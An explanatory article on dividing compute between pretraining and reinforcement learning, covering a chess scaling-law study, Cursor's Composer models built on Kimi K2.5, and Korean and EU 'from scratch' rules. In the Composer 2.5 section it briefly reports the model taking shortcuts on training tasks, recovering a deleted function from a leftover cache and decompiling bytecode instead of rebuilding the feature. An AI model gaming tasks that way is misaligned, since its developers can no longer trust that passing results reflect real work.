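| Pretraining loss | Before RL (%) | 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL (%) | 10¹⁹ FLOP (%) | 10²⁰ FLOP (%) | Gain per tenfold increase (points) |
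|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 6.3 | 9.1 | 11.6 | 14.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.50 | 10.4 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 24.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.45 | 17.0 | 32.4 | 37.7 | 43.1 | 5.4 |

A model with a loss of 0.45 scores higher after 10¹⁸ FLOP of RL than a model with a loss of 0.50 does after 10²⁰ FLOP. RL also widens the gap between them, from under 7 points at the start to 19.

### How well the law predicts

Pretraining loss predicted how the 36 runs would rank after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 at 10¹⁶ FLOP of RL and 0.99 at 10²⁰. It predicted scores before RL less precisely, so two models could have similar scores after SFT and still respond differently to RL. Mao and colleagues similarly found that their OLMo 2 checkpoints with the same starting score made very different gains.

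To test the formula, the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the other 35. The typical error was 1.0 percentage point when they used the model's measured loss and 1.9 points when they estimated the loss from $N$ and $T$. When they left out all the 680-million-parameter runs, the error on those runs was 4.8 points. This last figure better indicates how accurate the formula would be for models larger than any in the study.

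The score at the reference budget is partly an extrapolation. By the 10$N$ formula, even the longest run of a 20-million-parameter model used less than 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the fitted line must extend at least tenfold to reach 10²⁰. These runs are also the most likely to fall below a straight line, because only they were long enough to start levelling off.

That levelling off let the team estimate ceilings for the ten runs of this size, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as ScaleRL. The ceilings ranged from 12 to 47 per cent and were higher for models with a lower pretraining loss, although all ten had the same number of parameters and the same SFT and RL recipes. Better pretraining therefore raised the ceiling on its own, whereas in ScaleRL, Scout's higher ceiling could have come from its size or from better pretraining.

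### How to divide a fixed budget

For a given model size and total compute budget, a developer who pretrains for longer has less compute left for RL. Shen and colleagues compared the results from all their checkpoints. For models with 20 million parameters, RL's share of the compute in the best runs rose from 5 per cent at small budgets to 32 per cent at large ones. Excluding the small SFT stage, those shares correspond to added-compute ratios of about 0.05 and 0.47.

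At small compute budgets, starting RL earlier didn't help because the extra RL updates didn't make up for the weaker starting model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller improvements, and additional compute helped more when used for RL.

The team then used the law to score untested training plans, covering 13 model sizes, 260 total budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10²¹ FLOP, and about 400 ways of dividing each budget. At the budget where each size first became the best choice, the best RL share rose from about 20 per cent for 50 million parameters to about 28 per cent for 680 million. The best number of pretraining tokens stayed close to what the team would have chosen without any RL.

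In FLOP, those shares are added-compute ratios of about 0.25 and 0.39, compared with roughly 0.006 for R1-Zero. There are several reasons not to apply the chess ratios to language models, so this gap is not good evidence that DeepSeek did far too little RL.

More data reduces the loss much faster in chess than in language. In the fit by Shen and colleagues, the part of the loss that depends on data falls by 79 per cent when the number of tokens rises tenfold. With the exponent DeepMind estimated for language in 2022, it would fall by only 48 per cent. Pretraining may therefore stop yielding useful gains sooner in chess, which would favour an earlier switch to RL. Shen and colleagues warn against reading their numbers as predictions for language models.

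The best share is also hard to determine precisely, because quite different divisions of the budget near the optimum give almost the same score. The upward trend is more robust, since the whole range of near-optimal shares rises as the budget grows.

The shares are measured in FLOP. If RL used the hardware a third as efficiently as pretraining, 28 per cent of the FLOP would take 54 per cent of the GPU-hours, so a developer who pays by the GPU-hour would want to do less RL than the law implies.

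### What happens at larger budgets

The law can't be extended to the largest models, because it soon predicts impossible scores. According to the team's fit, no amount of pretraining can bring the chess loss below 0.412, since human moves are partly unpredictable. At that loss, $f$ gives 68 per cent after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, and the gain per tenfold increase is about 7 points. After 10²⁶ FLOP, about 90 times the compute behind the base model of Olmo 3 32B, the predicted score would be

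$$68 + 6 \times 7 = 110\%$$

The result gets worse if the pretraining data also grows to the size used for language models. Ten trillion tokens is about 200 times as many as in the largest chess run, which would add $1.7 \times \log_{10} 200$, or 3.9 points, to the gain from each tenfold increase. The prediction then becomes about 134 per cent.

The law fails because it treats a short stretch of an S-shaped curve as a straight line, and that curve's slope changes a lot over a full run. Assuming ScaleRL's longest run started at 30 per cent, its fitted curve rises by about 34 points per tenfold increase in compute at the midpoint, but by only about 9 once the model has made 93 per cent of its total gain. Shen and colleagues derive their formula from the same curve and say it doesn't mean RL can improve a model without limit. They also found that the formula failed on the easiest puzzles, where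 the strongest models were already close to a perfect score and their slopes were too low to fit it.

### More tries per puzzle

The advice changes if the model gets 16 tries at each puzzle. RL raised pass@16 quickly at first for the 20-million-parameter model, then more slowly. For the larger models, pass@16 stayed nearly flat during RL and sometimes fell slightly, consistent with Yue and colleagues' results in mathematics. Spending compute on more pretraining often raised pass@16 more than spending the same amount on RL. The best split of compute therefore depends on whether users need one reliable answer or can check many.

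SFT on the answers alone gave a higher pass@1 than SFT on reasoning traces. But for the 200- and 680-million-parameter models, the traces gave a higher pass@16, especially on hard puzzles, so the team used them in all its RL runs.

### How RL changes the choice of move

A chess position has a limited number of legal moves, so researchers can calculate the probability the model gives each one as well as count correct answers. For each puzzle, the team sampled 128 reasoning traces and averaged the move probabilities over them. They followed one model, with 50 million parameters and 4.6 billion tokens of pretraining, through 750 RL updates.

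If RL only sharpened the preferences the model had after SFT, the new probability of each move $a$ in position $s$ would be the old one raised to some power and rescaled:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{RL}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s)^{\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 2$, for example, a 3-to-1 preference for one move over another becomes 9-to-1. The order of the moves never changes, so a move in tenth place stays there. The best single value of $\alpha$ was 1.35 after 750 updates, so the model's probabilities did sharpen on average. But this uniform sharpening accounted for only 17 per cent of the change in the probabilities.

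The team then sorted the changes by what happened to the correct move. Three kinds stood out:

- **Amplified correct moves.** The correct move was already among the model's top three, and RL made it more likely. This was the main effect on easy puzzles.
- **Moves found in the tail.** The correct move had a probability below 5 per cent and was outside the top three, and RL brought it in. This became more common as the puzzles got harder.
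- **Amplified errors.** The correct move stayed outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move became more likely. This also became more common on hard puzzles.

On one of the hardest puzzles, the pretrained model gave about 95 per cent of its probability to a wrong move. SFT spread the probability over many moves, but the correct one was still unlikely. During RL the correct move became the most likely, but a different wrong move also kept a substantial share of the probability.

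RL can raise pass@1 without raising pass@16 partly because it amplifies errors. After RL, the model finds the right move more often on some puzzles, but on others it chooses a wrong move more consistently and stops sampling alternatives.

The moves found in the tail are evidence against the view that RL only selects what the model already prefers. But 5 per cent is a high cutoff for a move the model is supposed to almost never play, since a model that plays a move 5 per cent of the time has a 56 per cent chance of playing it at least once in 16 tries. The evidence is stronger when a puzzle needs several such moves, because a model that finds each of three moves 4 per cent of the time solves the puzzle only about once in 16,000 tries.

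The models' reasoning also changed during RL. They considered more alternatives at each point, and the moves they considered for themselves and for their opponent got better. But they didn't look further ahead, and they rarely worked out a long solution in full.

### Other evidence from chess

In these experiments, a model's knowledge of chess came mainly from the games in its pretraining. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) tried RL on general language models, whose only knowledge of chess came from their pretraining text. A separate network trained on chess graded the quality of each move, so the models got useful feedback even when they didn't find the best one. This often worked better than rewarding only the best move, but every model levelled off far below expert strength. The researchers found evidence that the pretrained models' poor grasp of chess was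 the cause, and that RL alone might not fix it.

*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* varied the examples used in SFT, which Shen and colleagues held fixed. Models trained to name the best move directly had the strongest results after RL, but their written reasoning often didn't match the move they chose. Models trained on sequences of several moves did about as well, their reasoning matched their moves, and their RL stage was more stable. A different SFT set might therefore have given the joint law different coefficients.

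### The same pattern in mathematics

Shen and colleagues also checked their main result on a language model. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model from random weights on 200 billion tokens, 70 per cent of them from mathematical web text, and saved 14 checkpoints between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. They then gave each checkpoint the same SFT and up to 3,000 RL updates on about 25,000 mathematics problems.

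Checkpoints with a lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL, and this correlation grew stronger as RL compute increased. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute also rose almost linearly with the logarithm of pretraining tokens. But the team, who call the experiment a qualitative case study, used only one model size, so they couldn't measure how parameter count affects the gain. They also didn't use the experiment to find the best way to divide a compute budget.

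### Starting RL before pretraining has finished

The chess results suggest that RL on a weakly pretrained model is a poor use of compute. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) found that RL nevertheless works surprisingly early in pretraining.

The team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them high-quality mathematics, and saved checkpoints during training. From each checkpoint, they compared RL alone, SFT alone, and SFT followed by RL. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL alone raised pass@1 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from about 2 to about 18 per cent. With about 10 billion or more tokens of pretraining, RL alone beat SFT alone and matched the two combined, although the model trained with RL alone had seen no worked solutions in post-training.

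The early gains varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal and others hardly at all. The scores from these checkpoints are the best of four runs. A good run and a bad one could have nearly identical rewards during training, so the developers couldn't have told them apart without a separate test.

RL alone also did less well on harder problems. On the competition problems in MATH, it added 5 to 10 points at every checkpoint but never caught up with SFT, probably because rewards were too rare. Bansal and colleagues found that increasing the number of attempts per question from 5 to 64 usually made little difference to the final score, and that 5 attempts took less compute early in training.

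Pass@32 fell slightly during RL when RL followed SFT on the same questions, but pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when RL started directly from a checkpoint. The team suggests that a model already trained on the solutions only refines them during RL, whereas one without that training must find its own. Some of the losses in pass@k that other researchers attribute to RL may therefore depend on the earlier SFT.

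In the June version of their paper, Bansal and colleagues conclude that introducing RL earlier is feasible and in some respects better than current practice. This is compatible with the chess results because Bansal and colleagues trained every run until it stopped improving and didn't hold total compute fixed. A checkpoint pretrained on 4 billion tokens can gain 16 points from RL even if further pretraining with the same compute would have helped more.

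### GPT-2 and the idea of a minimum ability

RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* notes that, according to several sources, RL for reasoning became workable only with base models from about 2024 onwards. A 2026 experiment by Hugh Zhang seems to contradict this. Zhang got GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, to score 24 per cent on GSM8K. On the same test, a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 had scored 33 per cent, and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM had scored 18 per cent when it answered without writing out its reasoning.

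However, Zhang's SFT data came from a newer model. GPT-2 therefore learned partly from a system with much better pretraining, as the Qwen and Llama models did when DeepSeek trained them on R1's solutions. The result shows that a network from 2019 can learn to solve a fair number of these problems, but not that RL alone could have reached that score from GPT-2's original weights. The 1-billion-parameter checkpoints are better evidence on that point because they had RL without any SFT.

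### "Reinforcement pre-training" starts from trained weights

Several recent methods apply RL to ordinary text instead of to problems with known answers. This would give RL far more data, since any document can supply the next words to predict. These methods often rely on a model that has already learned next-token prediction, as Bansal and colleagues point out, although the methods' names suggest that RL replaces pretraining.

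Reinforcement Pre-Training (2025) has the model reason before it predicts the next token and rewards it if the prediction matches the text. Its 14-billion-parameter model started from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so it had already been pretrained and had learned to reason from R1's examples.

RLP, short for "reinforcement learning pre-training", gives a more detailed reward. It measures how much the model's reasoning raises the probability of the token that comes next, so the reasoning can be rewarded even when the model's top guess is wrong. NVIDIA's researchers applied it to Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a finished base model, and to an intermediate checkpoint of their 12-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano.

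A third method, Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data, trains a model to predict a whole passage at a time and uses another language model to judge whether the prediction agrees with the original. It also started from finished base models, including Qwen3-4B-Base.

Bansal and colleagues came closest to starting from scratch, since they pretrained their own model from random weights. But the earliest checkpoint for which they report a clear gain from reinforcement learning had already trained on 4 billion tokens of text.

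## Cursor's Composer models: when the added training outweighs the base model

In the chess experiments, the best plans gave RL at most about a third of the compute. Cursor, the coding-tool company, says its own training supplied about three-quarters of the compute behind its Composer 2 model and 85 per cent of that behind Composer 2.5. The rest went into training another company's base model, which Cursor did not mention when it announced Composer 2.

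### Composer 1 and 1.5

Cursor released its first Composer model in October 2025. Cursor's *Composer* describes a mixture-of-experts model that the company specialised for software engineering through RL, but it doesn't name a base model, an omission Willison (2025) noted in *Composer*. When someone on Hacker News asked whether Composer was a fine-tune of an open model, Cursor researcher Sasha Rush replied only that "our primary focus is on RL post-training".

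For Composer 1.5, Cursor scaled RL 20-fold from Composer 1 on the same pretrained model, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement. Digital Applied reports that post-training took more compute than pretraining the base model, which puts the added-compute ratio above 1. If nearly all the post-training was RL, Composer 1's RL had already taken at least 5 per cent as much compute as pretraining. Outsiders can't convert these ratios to FLOP without knowing which base model Cursor used.

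Composer 1.5 scored 44.2 per cent on CursorBench, the company's own test, up from 38.0. It also gained 9 points on SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing reported software problems, and 8 on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. Cursor increased RL twentyfold, which is 1.3 tenfold increases, so these gains come to between 5 and 7 points per tenfold increase. Other changes may explain some of the gains, since Composer 1.5 also learned to write out its reasoning and summarise its own work.

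### The launch of Composer 2

Cursor released Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. In the launch post, Cursor called the model "frontier-level" and credited the improvement to its first continued pretraining run, but didn't name the base model, as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) points out.

VentureBeat reports that within hours, a developer who goes by Fynn found that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fynn recorded Cursor's network requests, and one of them contained an internal model name that began with "kimi-k2p5-rl". In a post that got 2.6 million views, Fynn concluded that the new model was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL".

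Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection and said that about a quarter of the compute had come from the base. Aman Sanger, a cofounder, called the omission "a miss" and promised to name the base of the next model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi had provided the foundation. It added that Cursor had access through Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

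Moonshot's statement answers the suspicion that Cursor had taken the model without permission, although VentureBeat still questioned whether Cursor had met the licence's attribution requirements. The two explanations for Cursor's silence are guesses. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) suggests that Cursor didn't want to admit it couldn't build a frontier model alone, while VentureBeat points to the company's valuation of nearly $30 billion and the political sensitivity of a Chinese base model.

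### Choosing a base model

Cursor's research team then described the training in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). They had considered three open models and compared them on three tests:

| Base model | Coding knowledge (%, higher is better) | Tracking edits to a file (error, lower is better) | Total loss on Cursor's code (millions, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2 | 86 | 13.81 |
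| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9 | 66 | 11.75 |
| GLM-5 | 79.2 | 92 | 14.11 |

The first test consists of questions that earlier Composer models could answer only by searching the web or reading a library's source code. In the second, the model has to reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The third measures how badly the model predicts Cursor's private code, which can't have been in its pretraining data.

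DeepSeek V3.2 did best on two of the three tests, but the team chose Kimi because its results were generally strong and it ran efficiently on their systems. They ignored the models' scores as coding agents because RL can change those scores so much that they are poor predictors of the final result.

Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview with Cursor's Federico Cassano, explains that the company wanted to get a useful model to its users quickly. It therefore trained an open base model further, rather than pretraining its own first, and specialised it for the way people use Cursor.

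### Continued pretraining, and what it did for RL

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor trained it further in three phases, mostly on code. The first phase used most of the compute and trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter second phase extended the sequences to 256,000 tokens, and the third was a brief round of SFT on coding tasks. Cursor counts this SFT as continued pretraining, although most developers would call it post-training.

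To test whether continued pretraining was worthwhile, Cursor tried it on a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. They trained three checkpoints with small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then gave each the same short SFT and the same RL. The checkpoints with lower loss after SFT had higher rewards after the same number of RL updates. Three checkpoints of one model are weak evidence on their own, but the result is consistent with the chess study.

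The team chose Kimi as the base even though its loss on their code was 18 per cent higher than DeepSeek's. That choice is consistent with their finding, because the experiment compared checkpoints of a single model and doesn't show that loss can rank models with different designs and training histories. Continued pretraining would also reduce Kimi's loss on code.

A small part of Composer 2 did start from random weights. These added layers predict several tokens ahead, which lets the finished model generate text faster. Cursor trained them to reproduce the main model's predictions.

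### Reinforcement learning on coding sessions

In the RL stage, the model worked on coding tasks in copies of the environment that Cursor's customers use, with the same tools. It made several attempts at each task, and the reward depended on whether the code was correct, concise and well engineered. Cursor never trained on the same task twice. Later in the run, Cursor chose harder tasks more often, judging difficulty by how many turns and how much reasoning the attempts had needed.

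The method resembles GRPO but doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation, because division can make a trivial difference in style count as much as the difference between broken and working code. In a group of two attempts, if one fails and earns 0 while the other earns 1, the standard deviation is 0.5 and division gives advantages of −1 and +1. If both are correct but earn 0.98 and 1 because one is slightly wordier, the standard deviation is 0.01 and division again gives −1 and +1. Without division, the advantages in the second case are only −0.01 and +0.01.

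A penalty for effort keeps the model quick on easy requests:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}$$

Here $x$ combines the number of tokens, tool calls and turns, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. For example, with $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, the first unit of effort adds 0.83 to the penalty and the hundredth adds 0.10. An unnecessary step in a simple task therefore adds much more to the penalty than one in a task that needs hundreds of steps.

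Many tasks involve more text than the model can take in at once. When Composer nears that limit, it writes a summary of about 1,000 tokens and continues from there. The final reward applies to the summaries as well as the code, so the model learns what it needs to keep. VentureBeat reports that, compared with a carefully written summarization prompt, this method halved the errors caused by compressing the text and used a fifth of the tokens.

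RL also produced unintended habits that the team had to correct. At times the model began leaving long stretches of reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the terminal, so the team added rewards to discourage such behaviour.

### What changed

Scores after all this training rose most on Cursor's own test:

| Score (%) | Kimi K2.5, run by Cursor | Kimi K2.5, reported by Moonshot | Composer 1.5 | Composer 2 |
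|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | 36.0 | – | 44.2 | 61.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 47.3 | 50.8 | 47.9 | 61.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 65.1 | 73.0 | 65.9 | 73.7 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 is 8.6 points ahead of Kimi when Cursor runs both, but only 0.7 ahead of the score Moonshot reports for Kimi with its own set-up. Some of the training's benefit on that test could come from the model learning to work with Cursor's tools. The 25-point gain on CursorBench is too large to dismiss, but that test consists of tasks from Cursor's own engineers, and the company designed the training to match such work. CursorBench tasks also have much shorter instructions than those in the SWE-bench tests, and the median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10.

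During RL, the average score and the best-of-k score (the best result in k attempts) both rose. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush takes this to suggest that the model was finding new ways to solve problems, which bears on the pass@k dispute described earlier. This is weak evidence unless k is large, because a model that only becomes more reliable will also get a higher best-of-k score when k is small.

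According to the report, Cursor had to send the new weights after every update to computers in the United States and Europe that were generating rollouts. It sent only the differences from the previous version, which compressed to a few gigabytes. A full copy with one byte per weight would take about 1,040 gigabytes. RL was changing the network very little at each step, even though the updates covered the full set of weights.

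### Composer 2.5

Cursor kept its promise with the next model by stating in *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) that the model was built on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint.

By then Composer was solving most of its training tasks and had little left to learn from them, so Cursor created harder ones as the run went on and used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as it had for Composer 2. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's existing tests pass. The model sometimes found shortcuts. It once recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct part of a library.

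Cursor also addressed the problem that a single reward carries very little information about a rollout of hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the model calls a tool that doesn't exist, recovers, and finishes the task, the final reward will barely reflect the mistake. Cursor's program goes back to that point, inserts a hint such as a list of the available tools, and records how the hint changes the model's token probabilities. It then trains the model to produce those probabilities without the hint. This gives the model a training signal at each token of the corrected message.

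*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in deeplearning.ai's newsletter The Batch, gives results from the independent tester Artificial Analysis. Composer 2.5 scored 63 on an index of coding tests, behind Claude Opus 4.7 with 67 and GPT-5.5 with 65. In its fast mode it cost $0.44 per task, while Opus at its highest setting cost $4.14.

### From shares to ratios and FLOP

If the base model accounts for a share $s$ of the total compute, the added-compute ratio is

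$$\frac{1-s}{s}$$

If the base model's share is a quarter, the ratio of added training to base training is 3. Robinson's figure was approximate, and a share of 30 per cent would give a ratio of 2.3, while 20 per cent would give 4. For Composer 2.5, BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reads a chart from Cursor as attributing 85 per cent to Cursor's own training and 7.5 per cent each to Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5, which makes the ratio about 5.7. The ratios for both models are far above the one-third threshold in the EU guidelines that the next section discusses.

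Kimi appears twice in that chart because K2.5 is itself a further-trained model. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then trained it on about 15 trillion more, including images, to make K2.5. By the $6N$ formula, the base took

$$6 \times 32 \text{ billion} \times 30.5 \text{ trillion} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

or about five times as much as the base model of Olmo 3 32B. If Cursor's shares are shares of FLOP, the rest follows:

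| Estimated FLOP | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 5.9 × 10²⁴ |
| Added by Cursor | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Total | 2.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.9 × 10²⁵ |

These are estimates, and the amounts of compute added by Cursor are the least certain. At $8N$ FLOP per token, 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is enough for RL on 69 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as in Kimi's pretraining. With rollouts of 200,000 tokens and 16 rollouts per task, Cursor would have needed about 21 million different tasks, since it never reused a task. Some of the compute went to continued pretraining, which needs no tasks, but the total still looks very high.

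One possible explanation is that Cursor was counting GPU-hours or money. If it used the same type of chip as Moonshot but a third as efficiently, three times the GPU-hours would only match Kimi's 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But Cursor trained on NVIDIA's recent B300 chips with low-precision numbers, which allow more operations per second, so each of its GPU-hours could have contained more work than one on an older chip.

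News reports differ on what the quarter measures. VentureBeat describes it as a share of the total compute used to build Composer 2, and eWeek as a share of the compute behind the final model, but The Decoder calls it a share of the "pretraining". If The Decoder is right, Cursor's continued pretraining would have been three times as large as Moonshot's pretraining, not counting RL. That would take more than 90 trillion tokens of text, so the other two versions are much more plausible.

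Cursor's technical report gives no total for FLOP, tokens or GPU-hours. Robinson's statement doesn't make clear whether the figure covers all the rollouts, many of which ran on Fireworks' machines, or the ordinary processors that ran hundreds of thousands of coding environments. The figure also may or may not include failed runs and experiments. The ratios of 3 and 5.7 are therefore the company's own figures, measured in an unknown unit.

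### "A fine-tune of Kimi" and "mostly our own training"

Fynn is right about where the weights came from. Composer 2 has Kimi's architecture, and Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had trained on about 30 trillion tokens. Moonshot's training matters more than its share of the compute suggests, because Cursor's RL depended on a capable base model. By the information estimates discussed earlier, most of Composer 2's information about programming languages, libraries and English must come from next-token prediction, and Moonshot did a great deal of that.

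By Robinson's figure, Cursor's added training accounted for most of the compute behind Composer 2. Describing the model as "just Kimi K2.5 with RL" understates that addition and leaves out the continued pretraining. The scores also make it hard to call Composer 2 a renamed Kimi, even allowing for a test that favours Cursor.

So both sides were right, one about where the training started and the other about how much followed. BestHub makes the opposite mistake to Fynn's when it concludes from the 85 per cent figure that most of Composer 2.5's capabilities came from Cursor. The share of compute doesn't measure how much each stage contributed to the model's abilities, because the later training might have achieved very little without the earlier training.

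Cursor should still have named the base model in its launch post. Customers who cared about licences, or about Chinese technology in the supply chain, needed that information however much training Cursor had added. The company could have written that it had further trained Kimi K2.5 with about three times the original compute, which would have disclosed both the base model and the scale of Cursor's own work.

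Other additions to open weights are much smaller. The added training for DaisyRose-27B used 144 GPUs for 18 days, or about 62,000 GPU-hours. Even if these were H100s running at their theoretical maximum throughout, the run used no more than 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 1 per cent of the estimate for Composer 2. Pretraining a 27-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, a plausible amount for a recent model, would take 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would make the added-compute ratio at most 14 per cent.

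### Why Cursor moved to training from scratch

When Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX in April 2026, it wrote that it had wanted to push its training much further but had been "bottlenecked by compute". The deal gave Cursor access to Colossus, the GPU cluster built by xAI, now SpaceXAI. According to The Batch, SpaceX also got the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion. In the Composer 2.5 announcement, Cursor said the two companies were training a "significantly larger model from scratch" with ten times the total compute.

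The ratios suggest a second reason. When RL takes 4 per cent as much compute as pretraining, as it did in GPU-hours for R1-Zero, a developer that inherits a base model avoids nearly all the compute. At Composer 2.5's ratio, the base was 15 per cent of the total, so repeating Kimi's pretraining would have raised Cursor's compute by about 18 per cent. (Learning to pretrain a trillion-parameter model well, including the failed attempts, would have added to that.) A developer that pretrains its own model can choose the model's size and what it learns from the beginning, and doesn't depend on what other companies release.

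Ten times the estimated total for Composer 2.5 is 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about twice the earlier figure for Grok 4. This result depends on the 85 per cent figure and is at least as uncertain. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* later reported on a new model with ten to twenty times the compute of earlier Cursor models and a size comparable to the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The model was to have no open-source base, handle work beyond coding, and be released within weeks.

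### Is Grok 4.5 that model?

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July 2026. Moon (2026), in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, calls it the first model that SpaceXAI trained with Cursor. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes Elon Musk calling it "Opus-class", a reference to Anthropic's large Claude models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that the two companies trained the model jointly, on data that included trillions of tokens from Cursor, and that it was Cursor's first model for more than software engineering.

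Grok 4.5 is very probably the model that Cursor had promised, because the partners, timing, size and purpose all match. However, Cursor's announcement doesn't use the phrase "from scratch" or connect Grok 4.5 with the earlier promise.

It is also unclear what Cursor trained from scratch. BestHub's *Grok Survives xAI Shutdown with 1.5‑T V9‑Medium Model* describes V9-Medium as xAI's own base model, with 1.5 trillion parameters, and says that Cursor's data was added in a "supplemental" training phase before fine-tuning and RL. BestHub's *Cursor Unveils 1.5‑Trillion‑Parameter Model Trained on 100K GPUs After Musk's Acquisition* gives the same size for Cursor's from-scratch model, which suggests that they are the same model. BestHub is a weak source, but its account fits a later announcement from Cursor that Grok 4.6 had a longer supplemental training run than Grok 4.5, so Grok 4.5 must have had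 one too.

If Grok 4.5 was developed from V9-Medium, then "from scratch" is true of the two companies together, because they used no outside weights. For Cursor's team, the change would be smaller than the phrase suggests, because they would again have contributed data and training to a base that others had pretrained, this time their partners.

Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier snapshot of Cursor's code. This gave the model an advantage of unknown size on CursorBench, Cursor's own test, and the company left that score out of its comparison. The technical report on Composer 2 had presented the test as free of such leaks because its tasks came from private work.

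SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August, two days after the release of Grok 4.6 (Cursor, 2026). The joint team has since changed the base model again. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* describes a larger base model than Grok 4.6's, followed by a longer RL run with more weight on problems that take many hours. Cursor still sells Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi, and said in July that it would release more models of that size.

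## Rules in South Korea, the European Union and California that depend on how added training is counted

How to describe training added to an existing model was a matter of credit and disclosure in the argument over Composer 2, but it can also decide who receives public money and who has to comply with a law. South Korea's government required teams in a national contest to train their models from the start. The European Commission compares the compute a developer adds with the compute used to train the original model. California adds the two together and compares the total with a fixed threshold.

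### South Korea's contest for a national model

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT is running a contest to develop a national foundation model, and it gives the competing teams GPUs and data. The ministry wants the country to depend less on foreign AI and the model to reach 95 per cent of the performance of leading global models. LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI led the five teams in the first round. According to SemiAnalysis, benchmark scores counted for 40 per cent of the result, expert review for 35 per cent and user testing for 25 per cent.

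Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the ministry asked for a domestic model whose developer had done everything from design to pretraining. Fine-tuning a foreign model didn't qualify. But Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* notes that some people in the industry pointed out that the guidelines never explicitly required development "from scratch". The phrase could cover a model's architecture, code, data or weights, and a team can borrow one of these without the others.

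### Upstage and the evidence of copying

Around the start of January 2026, critics accused Upstage, a startup in Seoul, of deriving its Solar Open 100B model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Park (2026) reports that Upstage denied this, said it had trained the model from scratch on original data, and held a public verification session.

The dispute turned on weight similarity and training logs. The usual measure of similarity between two lists of weights, $a$ and $b$, is cosine similarity:

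$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

If the weights scatter around zero, two independently trained networks have a cosine similarity close to 0, and a network and its copy have one close to 1. But some weights in a language model, such as the factors that keep signals within a normal range, tend to stay near a common positive value. Two unrelated lists of weights with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean first, would be about 0 for the same lists. A high cosine similarity in a few such layers is therefore weak evidence of copying. A low similarity doesn't prove independence either, because a developer can reorder a network's internal units without changing what it does.

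A training log is more direct evidence, because it records the model's loss from the first update. A network with random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens starts with a loss of about $\ln(100{,}000)$, or 11.5, while a network with copied weights would normally start far lower. A developer could fake a log, so saved checkpoints that outsiders can run make the log much more convincing.

The ministry later checked the technical reports of every team except Naver and concluded that those teams had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. Critics also faulted how Upstage and SK Telecom had credited other work, but the experts broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail either team.

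### Naver's borrowed encoder

The case against Naver Cloud was stronger. Its model, HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, used a vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen family. A vision encoder is a network that turns images into numbers a language model can work with. Finejin reports a cosine similarity of 99.5 per cent between Naver's encoder and Qwen's. The Asia Business Daily's *Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for Proprietary AI Models* reports that the Pearson correlation was also high, which a shared average value can't explain.

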